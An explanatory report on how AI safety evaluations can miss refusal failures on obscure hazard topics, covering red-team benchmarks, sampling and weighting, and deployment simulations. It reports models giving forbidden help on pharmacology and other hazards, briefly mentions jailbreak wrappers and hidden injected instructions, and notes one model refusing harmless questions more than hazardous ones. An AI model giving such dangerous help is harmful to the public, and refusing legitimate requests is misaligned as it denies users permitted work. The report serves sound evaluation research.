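# Estimating how often AI safeguards fail on obscure hazard topics

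## Why average refusal scores hide failures on obscure topics

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, will discuss almost any subject, including some where a good answer would help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests. Many also run classifiers, separate programs that read a conversation and block a dangerous answer before it reaches the user. A safeguard is anything, such as this training or a classifier, that stops a model from giving dangerous help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines the term similarly but covers only technical measures against misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any protective measure meant to keep an AI system from causing harm.

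A refusal failure is an answer that gives help the developer's policy forbids. The definition has to include the policy because a request can sound harmful without being forbidden. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten prompts that an earlier study had categorized as prohibited political activities. Answering one of them would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answered all ten could still have received a 100 percent failure rate for that category in the earlier study.

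### From a test set to a score

Evaluators look for refusal failures by red-teaming, which means deliberately searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. A fixed list of such inputs is a red-team test set, which anyone can run against any model. The evaluator sends each prompt to the model, then gives the prompt and answer to a judge, a person or model that decides whether the answer is a refusal failure. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of answers. Most of the research literature calls this fraction the attack success rate, because a refusal failure is a success for the attacker.

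Three early prompt sets shaped this practice. AdvBench has 520 prompts written by a language model. HarmBench has 400 text prompts and 110 that come with images. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wrote them by hand, guided by a summary of four companies' usage policies, and sorted them into seven broad categories. Their classifier gives each answer a 1 or a 0, and the score is the mean. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories and uses a finer scale. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, give a refusal zero. They rate any other answer from 1 to 5 for specificity and for persuasiveness, rescale each rating to run from 0 to 1, and average the two. An answer with a 4 for specificity and a 3 for persuasiveness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63.

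Later work relies heavily on these lists. The main test set in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) has 1,946 prompts, drawn from all of AdvBench, all of StrongREJECT, 200 prompts from HarmBench and samples from two other collections. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a review of 76 red-teaming papers, found that researchers often take their criteria for failure from earlier datasets and judges without stating them. Its own experiments also use AdvBench.

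The large developers now have their own test sets, but they still compare models by their performance on a collection of harmful requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handles challenging requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Five prompts in five hundred

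A hazard topic is a specific subject on which a model should refuse some requests. It is much narrower than a category. For example, one of HarmBench's seven categories covers chemical weapons, biological weapons and drugs, each of which includes many separate topics. A plain average weights each topic by its share of the prompts, and those shares can be odd. Souly and colleagues counted 24 prompts in AdvBench, about 5 percent of the set, that ask for the same kind of instructions about explosives.

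In a hypothetical evaluation, 495 of the 500 test prompts concern well-known dangers and five concern obscure topics. The model fails on 1 percent of requests about the well-known dangers and 20 percent of requests about the obscure topics. The evaluator should expect one failure among the five obscure prompts, but has about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) of seeing none.

The other two evaluators will hardly notice the failures either if they look only at the average. Five prompts are 1 percent of the set, so a 20 percent failure rate on them adds only 0.2 percentage points. The expected score is 1.19 percent, compared with 0.99 percent for a model that never fails on the obscure topics. With 500 prompts, chance alone typically moves a score of this size by about half a percentage point.

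The problem gets worse when a developer uses the average to measure progress. Suppose its next model fails half as often on the well-known dangers but three times as often on the obscure topics, 60 percent of the time instead of 20. The expected score falls from 1.19 to about 1.10 percent, so the new model looks safer.

Enlarging the test set without changing its mix of topics is inefficient. Doubling it to 1,000 prompts gives ten on obscure topics and still leaves an 11 percent chance of seeing no failure among them. Adding just nine obscure prompts to the original five lowers that chance to about 4 percent. This arithmetic shows that an average score would look much the same whether or not models fail more often on obscure topics. Establishing whether they do requires evidence from real models.

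### The survey statistician's version

Survey statisticians have worked on this problem for decades. If a health agency interviews a random sample of the public to learn about people with hearing defects, it will spend most of its money on people who hear well. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986), a review of the available methods, defines a rare population as a small subset of the total population, which can be anywhere from a tenth of the total to a thousandth or less. If a good separate list of the members exists, statisticians can sample from it in the ordinary way. They need special methods when no adequate list exists, as is the case for obscure hazard topics, since nobody has a complete list of them.

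Kalton and Anderson distinguish three purposes for surveying a rare population. The right-hand column of the table shows how each applies to the invented test set above. This assumes that the test set's mix of topics matches the mix of requests the evaluator cares about.

| What the survey estimates | In a survey of hearing | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| How many members there are, or their share of the total population | Share of people with a hearing defect | 1 percent of requests concern obscure topics |
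| An average or a proportion among the members | Share of those people who have hearing aids | The model fails on 20 percent of those requests |
| An average over the whole population, with non-members counted as zero | Cost of treating hearing defects per head of the whole population | Those failures add 0.2 points to the overall rate |

The bottom row is the product of the two rows above it. An average refusal score includes only that product, combined with the failures on everything else, so a reader cannot calculate the 20 percent from it.

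Estimating the share of requests that concern obscure topics also differs from estimating how often the model fails on them. If the share is 1 percent, a random sample of 500 requests provides 500 observations for the first estimate but only about five for the second. The best sampling plan differs too. Kalton and Anderson work through a case in which 5 percent of the population is rare, and one group with a tenth of the population contains four fifths of the rare members. To estimate the share of rare members, the best plan samples that group at 4.7 times the rate used for everyone else. To estimate an average among the rare members, the best ratio is 6.0 if every interview costs the same.

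The National Academies' *Improving Health Research on Small Populations* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop, describes a survey that illustrates the rest of the vocabulary. Researchers wanted to study the mental health of Cambodians in Long Beach, California, who had lived through the Pol Pot regime and come to the United States before 1993. Those refugees were the target population, the whole group the researchers wanted to draw a conclusion about. The frame, the list from which they drew their sample, was a list of households, and only about 12 percent of households included a refugee from the target population. A local expert walked the area and marked each household as likely or unlikely to be Cambodian, based on signs such as the footwear outside the door. This split the frame into two strata (singular "stratum"), which are non-overlapping groups fixed before sampling. The researchers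 then took every likely household and one in four of the unlikely ones. They found members of the target population in 58 percent of the likely households and 2 percent of the unlikely ones they sampled.

An unlikely household had a one-in-four chance of being selected (its inclusion probability), so each one in the sample represents four. Its weight, which determines how much it counts in the overall estimate, is 4, and the weight of a likely household is 1. Without weights, deliberate oversampling distorts the overall figure. If the evaluator in the illustration ran 100 obscure prompts and 400 ordinary ones, the raw failure rate would be 4.8 percent. Weighting the two groups by their actual shares of requests, 1 percent and 99 percent, brings the rate back to 1.19 percent, and the evaluator has 100 answers on obscure topics instead of five.

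The target population of a safeguard test is all the requests the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, and the frame is the list that supplies the test topics or prompts. Few test sets have a stated frame. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) is an exception because it generates test questions from a structured map of a subject, so the frame is every question the map could yield. When a few researchers write prompts by hand from a summary of usage policies, nobody can say how likely an obscure topic was to be included, and without those probabilities there is no sound way to weight the results.

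A sample's result can differ from the truth because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error comes from chance in which items are included, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is a systematic error that remains however large the sample gets. Kalton and Anderson cite a survey by random telephone dialling that underrepresented deaf people, which more calls of the same kind would not have corrected. A test set that leaves out a hazard topic has the same problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of prompts in the test. It puts no limit on the failure rate in use without a further assumption linking those prompts to what users send.

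### Three kinds of rarity

People who call a failure "rare" can mean quite different things by it, and the remedies differ.

Some topics are rare because users seldom ask about them. That is a fact about traffic. An evaluator who samples real conversations will find few requests on such a topic, and the topic will carry little weight in an estimate of how many bad answers a model gives in a day. It can still matter a great deal, since a single answer might be enough to do the damage. Test sets made from traffic inherit the gap. OpenAI describes its current benchmark for GPT-5.6 as representative of challenging examples from production data, and a topic that no user has yet raised has little chance of a place in it. (OpenAI also warns that error rates on this benchmark do not represent average traffic.)

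Other topics are rare only in the tests. Users may ask about them every day, but the people who write prompts have not thought of them or cannot easily check the answers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that red-teaming tends to cover risks that are easy to measure, that regulation addresses or that have caused public controversy. The rules for building a prompt set can also leave topics out. Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the leading models already refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. There are good reasons for both rules, including the need to keep published answers from becoming a hazard. But the first rule excludes topics on which those models fail, and the second makes it hard to include topics with little public literature. Writing more prompts on the missing topics would fix this kind of rarity.

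A model may also fail only rarely on the same request, even when the topic is famous and every test set covers it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and dangerous help on another. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that if a prompt draws a harmful answer on 1 percent of tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is 98 percent. HarmBench cannot detect such failures because Mazeika and colleagues assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Kaur discusses a published test of Anthropic's Claude 2 that sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced a harmful answer, and for one of those four, only about half of the model's answers were harmful.

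All of these can produce a test result with no failures, so they are easy to confuse. The 20 percent failure rate in the illustration could mean that the model always fails on one in five obscure requests and never on the others, or that it has a one in five chance of failing each time it answers any obscure request. If the evaluator collects one answer to each of the five prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is 33 percent in both cases. With five answers per prompt, the chance drops to 0.4 percent in the second case but stays at 33 percent in the first, where only adding new prompts would lower it.

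To estimate a failure rate for obscure topics, an evaluator first identifies what the standard test sets leave out, then chooses which rate to estimate, lists the hazard topics, sorts them into strata and divides the test budget. The evaluator then runs the tests, adding prompts wherever failures appear and using judges who know the technical field. Finally, the evaluator puts bounds on the rates, combines the strata, looks for failures that appear only when prompts are repeated, and decides what conclusions the results support.

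## What standard test sets leave out, and how failure rates differ by topic

Models fail much more often on some subjects than on others, even when their scores on the standard test sets look nearly perfect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has had a failure rate as low as zero on one of these sets, AdvBench. In *SoSBENCH*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave it 3,000 prompts about scientific hazards, and its failure rate was 50.3 percent.

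### Six sciences

Jiang and colleagues wanted requests that take specialist knowledge to understand. They took their starting terms from official documents, including a fire-safety standard for chemicals, the international rules for transporting radioactive material, US drug schedules and the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. They added other names for the chemicals and drugs, such as technical synonyms, formulas and trade names, from a public chemical database. They put the terms into templates, some of them from AdvBench, and used a language model to rewrite the resulting prompts into a more varied set. The benchmark has 500 prompts in each of six subjects.

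They ran it on 26 models, most from 2025. GPT-5 judged every model's answers against one written policy, so a developer with a looser policy would count fewer refusal failures. The table gives the failure rates of five 2025 models, in percent.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Medicine | Pharmacology | Physics | Psychology | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 33.2 | 41.8 | 10.4 | 14.2 | 20.4 |
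| GPT-4.1 | 37.4 | 31.4 | 57.0 | 85.0 | 41.0 | 49.8 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.4 | 34.2 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 29.4 | 43.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with thinking | 5.6 | 15.8 | 12.6 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 80.6 | 96.4 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 84.9 |

GPT-5's rate ranges from 10.4 percent in physics to 41.8 percent in pharmacology. With 500 prompts per subject, chance in the choice of prompts would typically shift that difference by about 2.6 percentage points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because many prompts share a term, but chance still can't plausibly explain a 31-point gap.

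Pharmacology has the highest failure rate for 24 of the 26 models. The order of the other subjects varies by model. GPT-5 does best in physics, while Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse in physics than in biology, chemistry or psychology. One model's weak subjects are therefore only a rough guide to another's.

The overall figures also depend on how the prompts are divided among subjects. GPT-5's 20.4 percent is a plain average of the six subjects, because each has the same number of prompts. If half the prompts had been about pharmacology and the rest had been split evenly among the other five subjects, its overall figure would have been about 29 percent.

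Even these subjects are much broader than hazard topics. A rate of 41.8 percent for pharmacology could be an average over some topics on which GPT-5 nearly always refuses and others on which it nearly always helps.

### The filter behind the rates

Jiang and colleagues chose the prompts in SoSBench partly by whether they drew harmful answers, so the set is not a random sample of dangerous requests, or even of the prompts that their own procedure generated. They first tried candidate prompts on three small models with weak safeguards and had a classifier check the answers. They left out the question about a term if none of the three models gave a harmful answer to any version of it. When they generated further prompts, they also favored starting points that had already drawn harmful answers.

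As a hypothetical example, suppose 600 of 1,000 candidate prompts pass the filter, and a stronger model fails on 250 of those 600 but on only 20 of the 400 rejected prompts. The benchmark would show a failure rate of 42 percent, compared with 27 percent for the full pool.

The filter may also remove some of the most obscure topics. Jiang and colleagues reason that if the small models produce nothing harmful, stronger ones will probably refuse too or lack the knowledge to answer. But a small model may produce nothing harmful because it never learned about the subject, and a larger model may know it well. So the filter probably raises the average failure rate while hiding some topics that an evaluator would most want to find.

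StrongREJECT has the opposite bias, because Souly and colleagues kept only prompts that the leading models already refused. Any difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks would partly be due to these selection rules.

Another weakness of the comparison with AdvBench is that the two results came from different judges. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, judged GPT-4.1's answers on AdvBench and found a failure rate of zero, while GPT-5 judged its answers on SoSBench and found a rate of 50.3 percent. But the change of judge seems unlikely to explain a 50-point gap, because when Jiang and colleagues compared both judges with human labels on the same answers, LlamaGuard was 84.9 percent accurate and GPT-5 was 85.2 percent accurate.

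### One new category at Anthropic

SoSBench was a new test, but Anthropic found something similar by adding a single category, on illegal and controlled substances, to an established one. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety and capability report released with the model in April, uses the expanded test to compare the model with Claude Opus 4.6 on single harmful requests.

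Mythos Preview failed on 2.16 percent of the requests overall and Opus 4.6 on 0.73 percent. Anthropic attributes this gap almost entirely to the new category, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5 percent.

These numbers imply that the category has less than about 7 percent of the weight in the average, because a difference of more than 20 points within it produces an overall difference of only 1.4 points (1.43 / 20 ≈ 0.07).

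Anthropic also ran a harder set of harmful requests that has no prompts on illegal substances. Mythos Preview failed on 0.86 percent of those and Opus 4.6 on 0.81 percent, a difference well within the margin of error. Anyone who saw only these results would have had no reason to suspect that the newer model failed on a quarter of requests in one category.

Drugs are hardly an obscure subject, but until then this test had no category for them. Anthropic says it added the category to measure and drive improvement, including in models for general release. (Mythos Preview itself went only to a limited group of partners.)

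It is harder to tell whether the problem has gone away. In the summary of its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's responses to prompts about its usage policy as similar to those of earlier models. That overall comparison can't show whether the problem remains, because a category with so little weight barely moves the average.

### What coverage audits count

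Researchers have no complete list of hazard topics to check test sets against, so they have measured coverage in other units. Their percentages cannot be compared with one another, and none of them is the share of hazard topics covered.

In the broadest audit, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues sorted 210 benchmarks by whether people are already aware of the risk being tested and whether they understand how it arises. They classed 170 (81 percent) as testing known risks with prompts or triggers fixed in advance, 33 as searching for new forms of a risk that researchers already anticipate, and only two as looking for risks that nobody had foreseen. A fixed list can show that a model has improved on the listed items, but testers can't use it to find topics that its writers did not think of.

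Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the benchmarks are explicit about how much they cover. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether a model handled a topic well or the test never included it. Most of the benchmarks (166) rely mainly or entirely on pass or fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm.

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) collected attacks (methods for making a model misbehave) from 932 research papers and sorted them into 507 types. They arranged the types in a grid with four rows for the attacker's goal and six columns for the kind of method. HarmBench and two benchmarks for AI agents together cover at most six of the 24 cells, or 25 percent. AdvBench, StrongREJECT and one other benchmark add no new cells.

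That 25 percent depends heavily on how one counts. Two of the six covered cells are only partly covered, and without them the figure is four in 24, or 17 percent. If each cell is weighted by the number of attack types in it, coverage rises to about 80 percent, because the benchmarks test the cells that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the unweighted figure because they think weighting treats research attention as a measure of a threat's importance. This is a good objection, but treating every cell as equally important is also a choice. Any report that a test set covers some percentage of hazard topics has the same problem, because one can usually raise the percentage by splitting familiar topics more finely.

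A third approach does not start with a list of categories. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, pooled the prompts from five open benchmarks and converted each prompt into a set of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm then grouped the prompts into six clusters, with a silhouette score of 0.470. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when prompts are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster, so 0.470 indicates clusters that are distinct but overlap somewhat.

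The benchmarks fill these clusters unevenly. One concentrates on privacy and another on self-harm, so a model could do well on either while failing badly on the other's main subject. The evidence is exploratory. Bennion and colleagues planned their sample for 85 percent confidence instead of the usual 95, and prompt length varies greatly between benchmarks, which may affect the grouping. More fundamentally, the map includes only prompts from the five benchmarks, so a hazard topic that all five omit would not appear on it.

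A category covered in one language can also be missing in another. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, examined the Hausa, Swahili and French content of 20 datasets. They treated each language within a dataset as a separate item, 25 in all, because a dataset advertised as covering 14 languages may have only a few hundred machine-translated prompts in one of them. They found no material on self-harm or sexual content originally written in Hausa or Swahili. French coverage was better on most measures.

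In one of their comparisons, a single team had used the same process to translate and check material in two African languages, Swahili and Hausa. The Swahili text easily met the team's own standard for translation quality, but the Hausa text did not. Anthropic's test of Mythos Preview found little difference between languages, but it used only Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian.

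Even a benchmark that includes a narrow subject may have very few prompts on it. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 prompts for *FORTRESS* about threats to national security and public safety, and reported results for ten subdomains, which have between nine and 87 prompts each. They acknowledge that their results for niche areas are statistically weak.

Some newer benchmarks are broader. *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 disciplines with 2,400 hazardous questions. It includes all six of SoSBench's subjects and adds computer science, sociology, environmental science, economics, law, and agricultural and food science. For the disciplines that deal with physical materials, Li, Xiong and colleagues started from 1,548 controlled substances in international and national regulations. For the others, such as economics and law, they started from documented kinds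 of misuse because no such list exists.

Li and colleagues also criticize SoSBench for putting its questions in wrappers designed to get past safeguards, but Jiang and colleagues describe the 3,000 prompts as plain requests and the attacks as a separate experiment. Li and colleagues correctly object that Jiang and colleagues screened the prompts on small models. Li and colleagues report SciHazard results for each of 31 systems but not for each discipline, so the results do not yet show how failure rates vary across its wider range.

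### Why rates differ between topics

A high failure rate on an obscure topic could come from the model or from the measurement. The model may have had less safety training on the topic, or it may not detect that a request is dangerous. The measurement may be unreliable because the policy is looser or open to dispute, which leaves it unclear whether an answer is a failure, or because the judge makes more mistakes on that topic.

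Measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because models behave so differently on the same prompts. With the same judge, failure rates in pharmacology were 85.0 percent for GPT-4.1, 41.8 percent for GPT-5 and 11.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 offer a closer comparison because both come from one developer, and the newer model behaved differently on controlled substances.

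A low failure rate is not always a sign of good judgment, because a model that refuses everything has a failure rate of zero. Mythos Preview refused only 0.06 percent of harmless requests in Anthropic's standard test, against 0.71 percent for Opus 4.6, so some of its failures on controlled substances might come from a greater willingness to answer in general. That is probably not the full explanation, because it should also have raised the model's failure rate on the harder test set, where the rate did not rise.

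The best evidence that models have trouble recognizing danger comes from SciHazard's harmless questions. Li and colleagues wrote 600 of them using the same alarming vocabulary as the hazardous ones but with a legitimate purpose, such as detection or emergency treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 74.8 percent of the harmless questions and only 54.5 percent of the hazardous ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused about 54 percent of each. Models that could tell the two kinds apart reliably would not produce numbers like these. (An answer to a hazardous question is not always a refusal failure, since it may contain nothing useful, but that does not explain why a model would refuse the harmless questions more often.)

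SoSBench was likely to run into the same difficulty, because Jiang and colleagues told the model that generated its prompts to make them look innocuous to a general reader but recognizably harmful to an expert. Neither benchmark shows that recognition gets worse as topics get more obscure. Showing that would require failure rates broken down by how hard each prompt is to understand. Jiang and colleagues rated 28 percent of their prompts easy to understand, 62 percent medium and 10 percent hard, but they do not give a failure rate for each level.

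Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 78.4 percent of the pharmacology prompts when it answered directly and on 37.4 percent when it reasoned first. This suggests that the model had often learned enough to refuse but did not apply what it had learned when it answered immediately. Reasoning does not lower the failure rate in every case, however. Mythos Preview failed on 2.65 percent of harmful requests with reasoning and 1.67 percent without it.

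Jiang and colleagues favor the explanation that models fail more often in some fields because their safety training covered those fields less. They point out that models do worse in fields that earlier benchmarks covered less, such as pharmacology. They do not test the idea, which would require knowing how many training examples each topic had. Their results for six models specialized in scientific or medical subjects give it some indirect support. If models failed only because they did not recognize hazards, extra knowledge of a field ought to help. Yet a model specialized in biology failed on 90.2 percent of the biology prompts, and one specialized in medicine failed on 68.6 percent of the medical ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra scientific training weakened earlier safety training, or that the developers added too little safety training afterwards. This is still a guess,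 because there are no results for the same models before they were specialized.

Disagreement over policy could plausibly explain the failures in pharmacology in particular. Some of the pharmacology terms come from a US schedule of drugs that have accepted medical uses, and a question about such a drug can be close to one that a doctor or patient might ask. The terms for medicine, where GPT-5 had its second-highest failure rate, come from a list of illnesses and body parts, which are not hazards in themselves. But the psychology terms come from lists of mental disorders, which people discuss just as freely, and GPT-5 failed on only 14.2 percent of those prompts. So we can't predict a high failure rate just because a topic's terms are in everyday use.

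Judge error could produce these differences only if it varied widely between subjects. A judge that made the same mistakes equally often in every subject would shrink the gap between pharmacology and physics. But Jiang and colleagues reported a single accuracy figure, 85 percent, for all six subjects combined, so GPT-5 could still be much worse at judging pharmacology than physics.

A low failure rate can also mislead, because a model without knowledge of a topic cannot give dangerous help with it. Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they had the knowledge to answer harmless questions about the same terms. The models usually answered yes, which suggests that most of their safe answers were real refusals, though such self-reports are weak evidence. Distinguishing refusal from ignorance matters most for obscure topics, because a later model may have the missing knowledge.

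An evaluator could test these explanations separately. Asking about the same hazard in plain and in specialist language keeps the topic and the policy constant, so a higher failure rate for the specialist version would point to poor recognition. Experts could regrade a sample of the pharmacology answers under the developer's written policy to show how many failures are mistakes by the judge and how many are disagreements about the rules. Testing the role of safety training requires counting the training examples on each topic, which only the developer can do for most of these models.

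## Choosing which failure rate to estimate, and measuring how often each hazard comes up

Because failure rates differ so much between topics, any overall rate depends on how much weight each topic gets. The right weights depend on which decision the rate will inform, so an evaluator has to identify that decision first. Some weightings also require knowing how often users raise each hazard, which is hard to measure when a hazard comes up in one conversation in ten thousand.

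### Four rates for four decisions

Suppose an evaluator sorts the requests a model should refuse into strata. In stratum h, the model fails on a share rₕ of requests. Wₕ is the stratum's share of all such requests in real traffic, and sₕ is a score for how much harm one failure there could do.

The table shows four possible rates for the invented test from earlier. In that test, 99 percent of requests concern well-known dangers, and the safeguards fail on 1 percent of them. The other 1 percent of requests concern obscure topics, and the safeguards fail on 20 percent of those. The table also assumes, again for illustration, that a failure on an obscure topic does 50 times as much harm as a failure on a well-known danger.

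| Rate | Formula | Illustration | Decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in one stratum | rₕ = failures in h / requests in h | 1% and 20% | Where to add safety training or a classifier |
| Average weighted by traffic | Σ Wₕrₕ | 1.19% | How many bad answers to plan for in ordinary use |
| Average weighted by severity | Σ Wₕsₕrₕ / Σ Wₕsₕ | 7.4% | Whether to release a model when a few failures could do most of the damage |
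| Rate in the worst stratum | largest rₕ | 20% | Whether the model can withstand someone who chooses the topic |

The other three rates all depend on the stratum rate, which can be estimated without traffic data. Its drawback is the number of tests required, since every stratum needs enough of its own.

The severity-weighted average depends heavily on harm scores that nobody can measure well. If a failure on an obscure topic does 10 times as much harm as one on a common topic, rather than 50 times as much, the average falls from 7.4 to 2.7 percent. An evaluator who uses this rate should publish the scores and show how the result changes with them.

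The worst-stratum rate is easy to overestimate, because the highest of many noisy results is usually too high. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5 percent in each of 50 strata, and the evaluator runs 20 tests in each. There is a 98 percent chance that at least one stratum will show three or more failures, an observed rate of 15 percent or higher. The evaluator should retest the worst strata with new prompts before reporting this rate. The rate also tends to rise as the strata get narrower, so readers need to know how the evaluator drew the strata to interpret it.

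### Answers, requests and whole systems

Each of these rates can be per answer or per request. If request i leads to a refusal failure with probability pᵢ on each try, the rate per answer is the average of pᵢ. The rate per request is the share of requests with at least one failure in n independent tries, which is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

The failure rate per answer and the failure rate per request can differ a great deal. If one request in 100 fails half the time and the others never fail, the rate per answer is 0.5 percent, and about 1 percent of requests will fail at least once in ten tries. If all 100 requests fail 0.5 percent of the time, the rate per answer is the same, but 4.9 percent of requests will fail at least once in ten tries. The rate per answer is better for estimating the volume of bad answers, while the rate per request is better for estimating what a persistent user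 could get.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has examples of both. In its test of conversations meant to break down the model's refusals, where an attacker is allowed n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In its test of malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, OpenAI averages over queries, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 percent of the time. If every query had the same independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 queries would have about a 19 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

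Scoring over many attempts also makes the result more sensitive to the judge's errors, because one wrong label can turn a pass into a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that scores vary more in tests with many attempts, where both the model and the automated grader have to perform correctly every time.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to test the model alone or the full system with its classifiers. If the classifiers miss a share mₕ of the model's refusal failures in stratum h, the full system's failure rate there is rₕ × mₕ. The evaluator has to measure mₕ in that same stratum. For example, if the model failed on 20 percent of obscure requests and the classifiers missed 5 percent of failures on average across all topics, the system's failure rate on obscure requests would appear to be 1 percent. But if the classifiers were also trained on few examples of these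 topics and missed half the failures there, the actual rate would be 10 percent.

A good result for the full system can also hide a weak model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biosecurity test in which an early version of the model, with its biological classifiers turned off, refused only 2.1 percent of requests. The model sometimes substituted a harmless input before it helped, so not all the other responses were straightforward failures. The versions with full production safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

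The full system's failure rate is the relevant one for most users. The bare model's rate also matters because, as SecureBio points out, attackers may get past the classifiers and a developer may turn them off for trusted customers.

### Hard prompts and representative traffic

A developer can test a model on prompts chosen for their difficulty or on a sample of what users send. OpenAI did both for GPT-5.6. It built its hard set around cases that its existing models handled badly, because those models had nearly stopped failing on its older tests. A set like this can show whether a new model has improved on known weaknesses, but not how often the model will fail in use.

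For that, OpenAI simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models:

1. It drew a uniform random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, GPT-5.5.
2. It removed GPT-5.5's last answer from each conversation and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one.
3. An automated grader labelled the new answers for content that OpenAI's policies forbid.

OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.6 Sol, each ending in one answer from the model, would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI ran both tests without system-level safeguards, so the estimate is for the model alone.

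The figure of 8.6 per 100,000 is a share of all turns, most of which are harmless. If one turn in 1,000 gives the model an opening to write harassment, the model fails on 8.6 percent of those turns. If one turn in 100 does, it fails on 0.86 percent. Estimating the failure rate on a hazard therefore also requires measuring how often the hazard comes up.

To check the simulation, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own past conversations and compared the results with the rates it had measured for GPT-5.5 in use. In the median category, the larger of the two rates was 1.2 times the smaller. An error of that size would put the true harassment rate between about 7.2 and 10.3 per 100,000. But half the categories had errors at least that large, and the larger errors were mostly in categories with few violations.

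OpenAI considers these larger errors mostly consistent with chance, which is plausible. In a hypothetical sample of 200,000 turns, a rate of 8.6 per 100,000 produces about 17 violations, and chance alone typically shifts that count by about a quarter. A rate of one in 200,000 produces one violation on average, and none 37 percent of the time. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Many obscure hazards are probably rarer than that.

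OpenAI used the same model and conversations on both sides of the comparison that produced the 1.2-fold figure, so that figure also doesn't measure forecast error. When OpenAI compared forecasts for several GPT-5 models with what happened after release, the median error was 1.5-fold, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

### How well the forecasts did

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report the fullest test of the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 releases, and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The table compares three results for that model. Some of the categories, such as hate, concern offensive content more than help with dangerous activities.

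| Category | Failures on hard prompts (%) | Forecast from simulation (per 100,000 turns) | Measured after release (per 100,000 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 5.7 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

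The failure rate for harassment was about 330 times as high on the hard prompts as in actual use. For sexual content the ratio was only about 60, so no single factor can convert one rate to the other for every category. A model can also fail in use despite a perfect score on the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing, but it produced 11.4 violations per 100,000 turns in use.

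Williams and colleagues also checked whether each method could predict if a violation would become more or less common with a new model. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where the score was always zero and so could not show a change.

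Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like its predecessor predicted the rates themselves nearly as well. This method gave the better forecast in nine of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no evidence that the simulation was more accurate overall. The simulation did better in categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before release.

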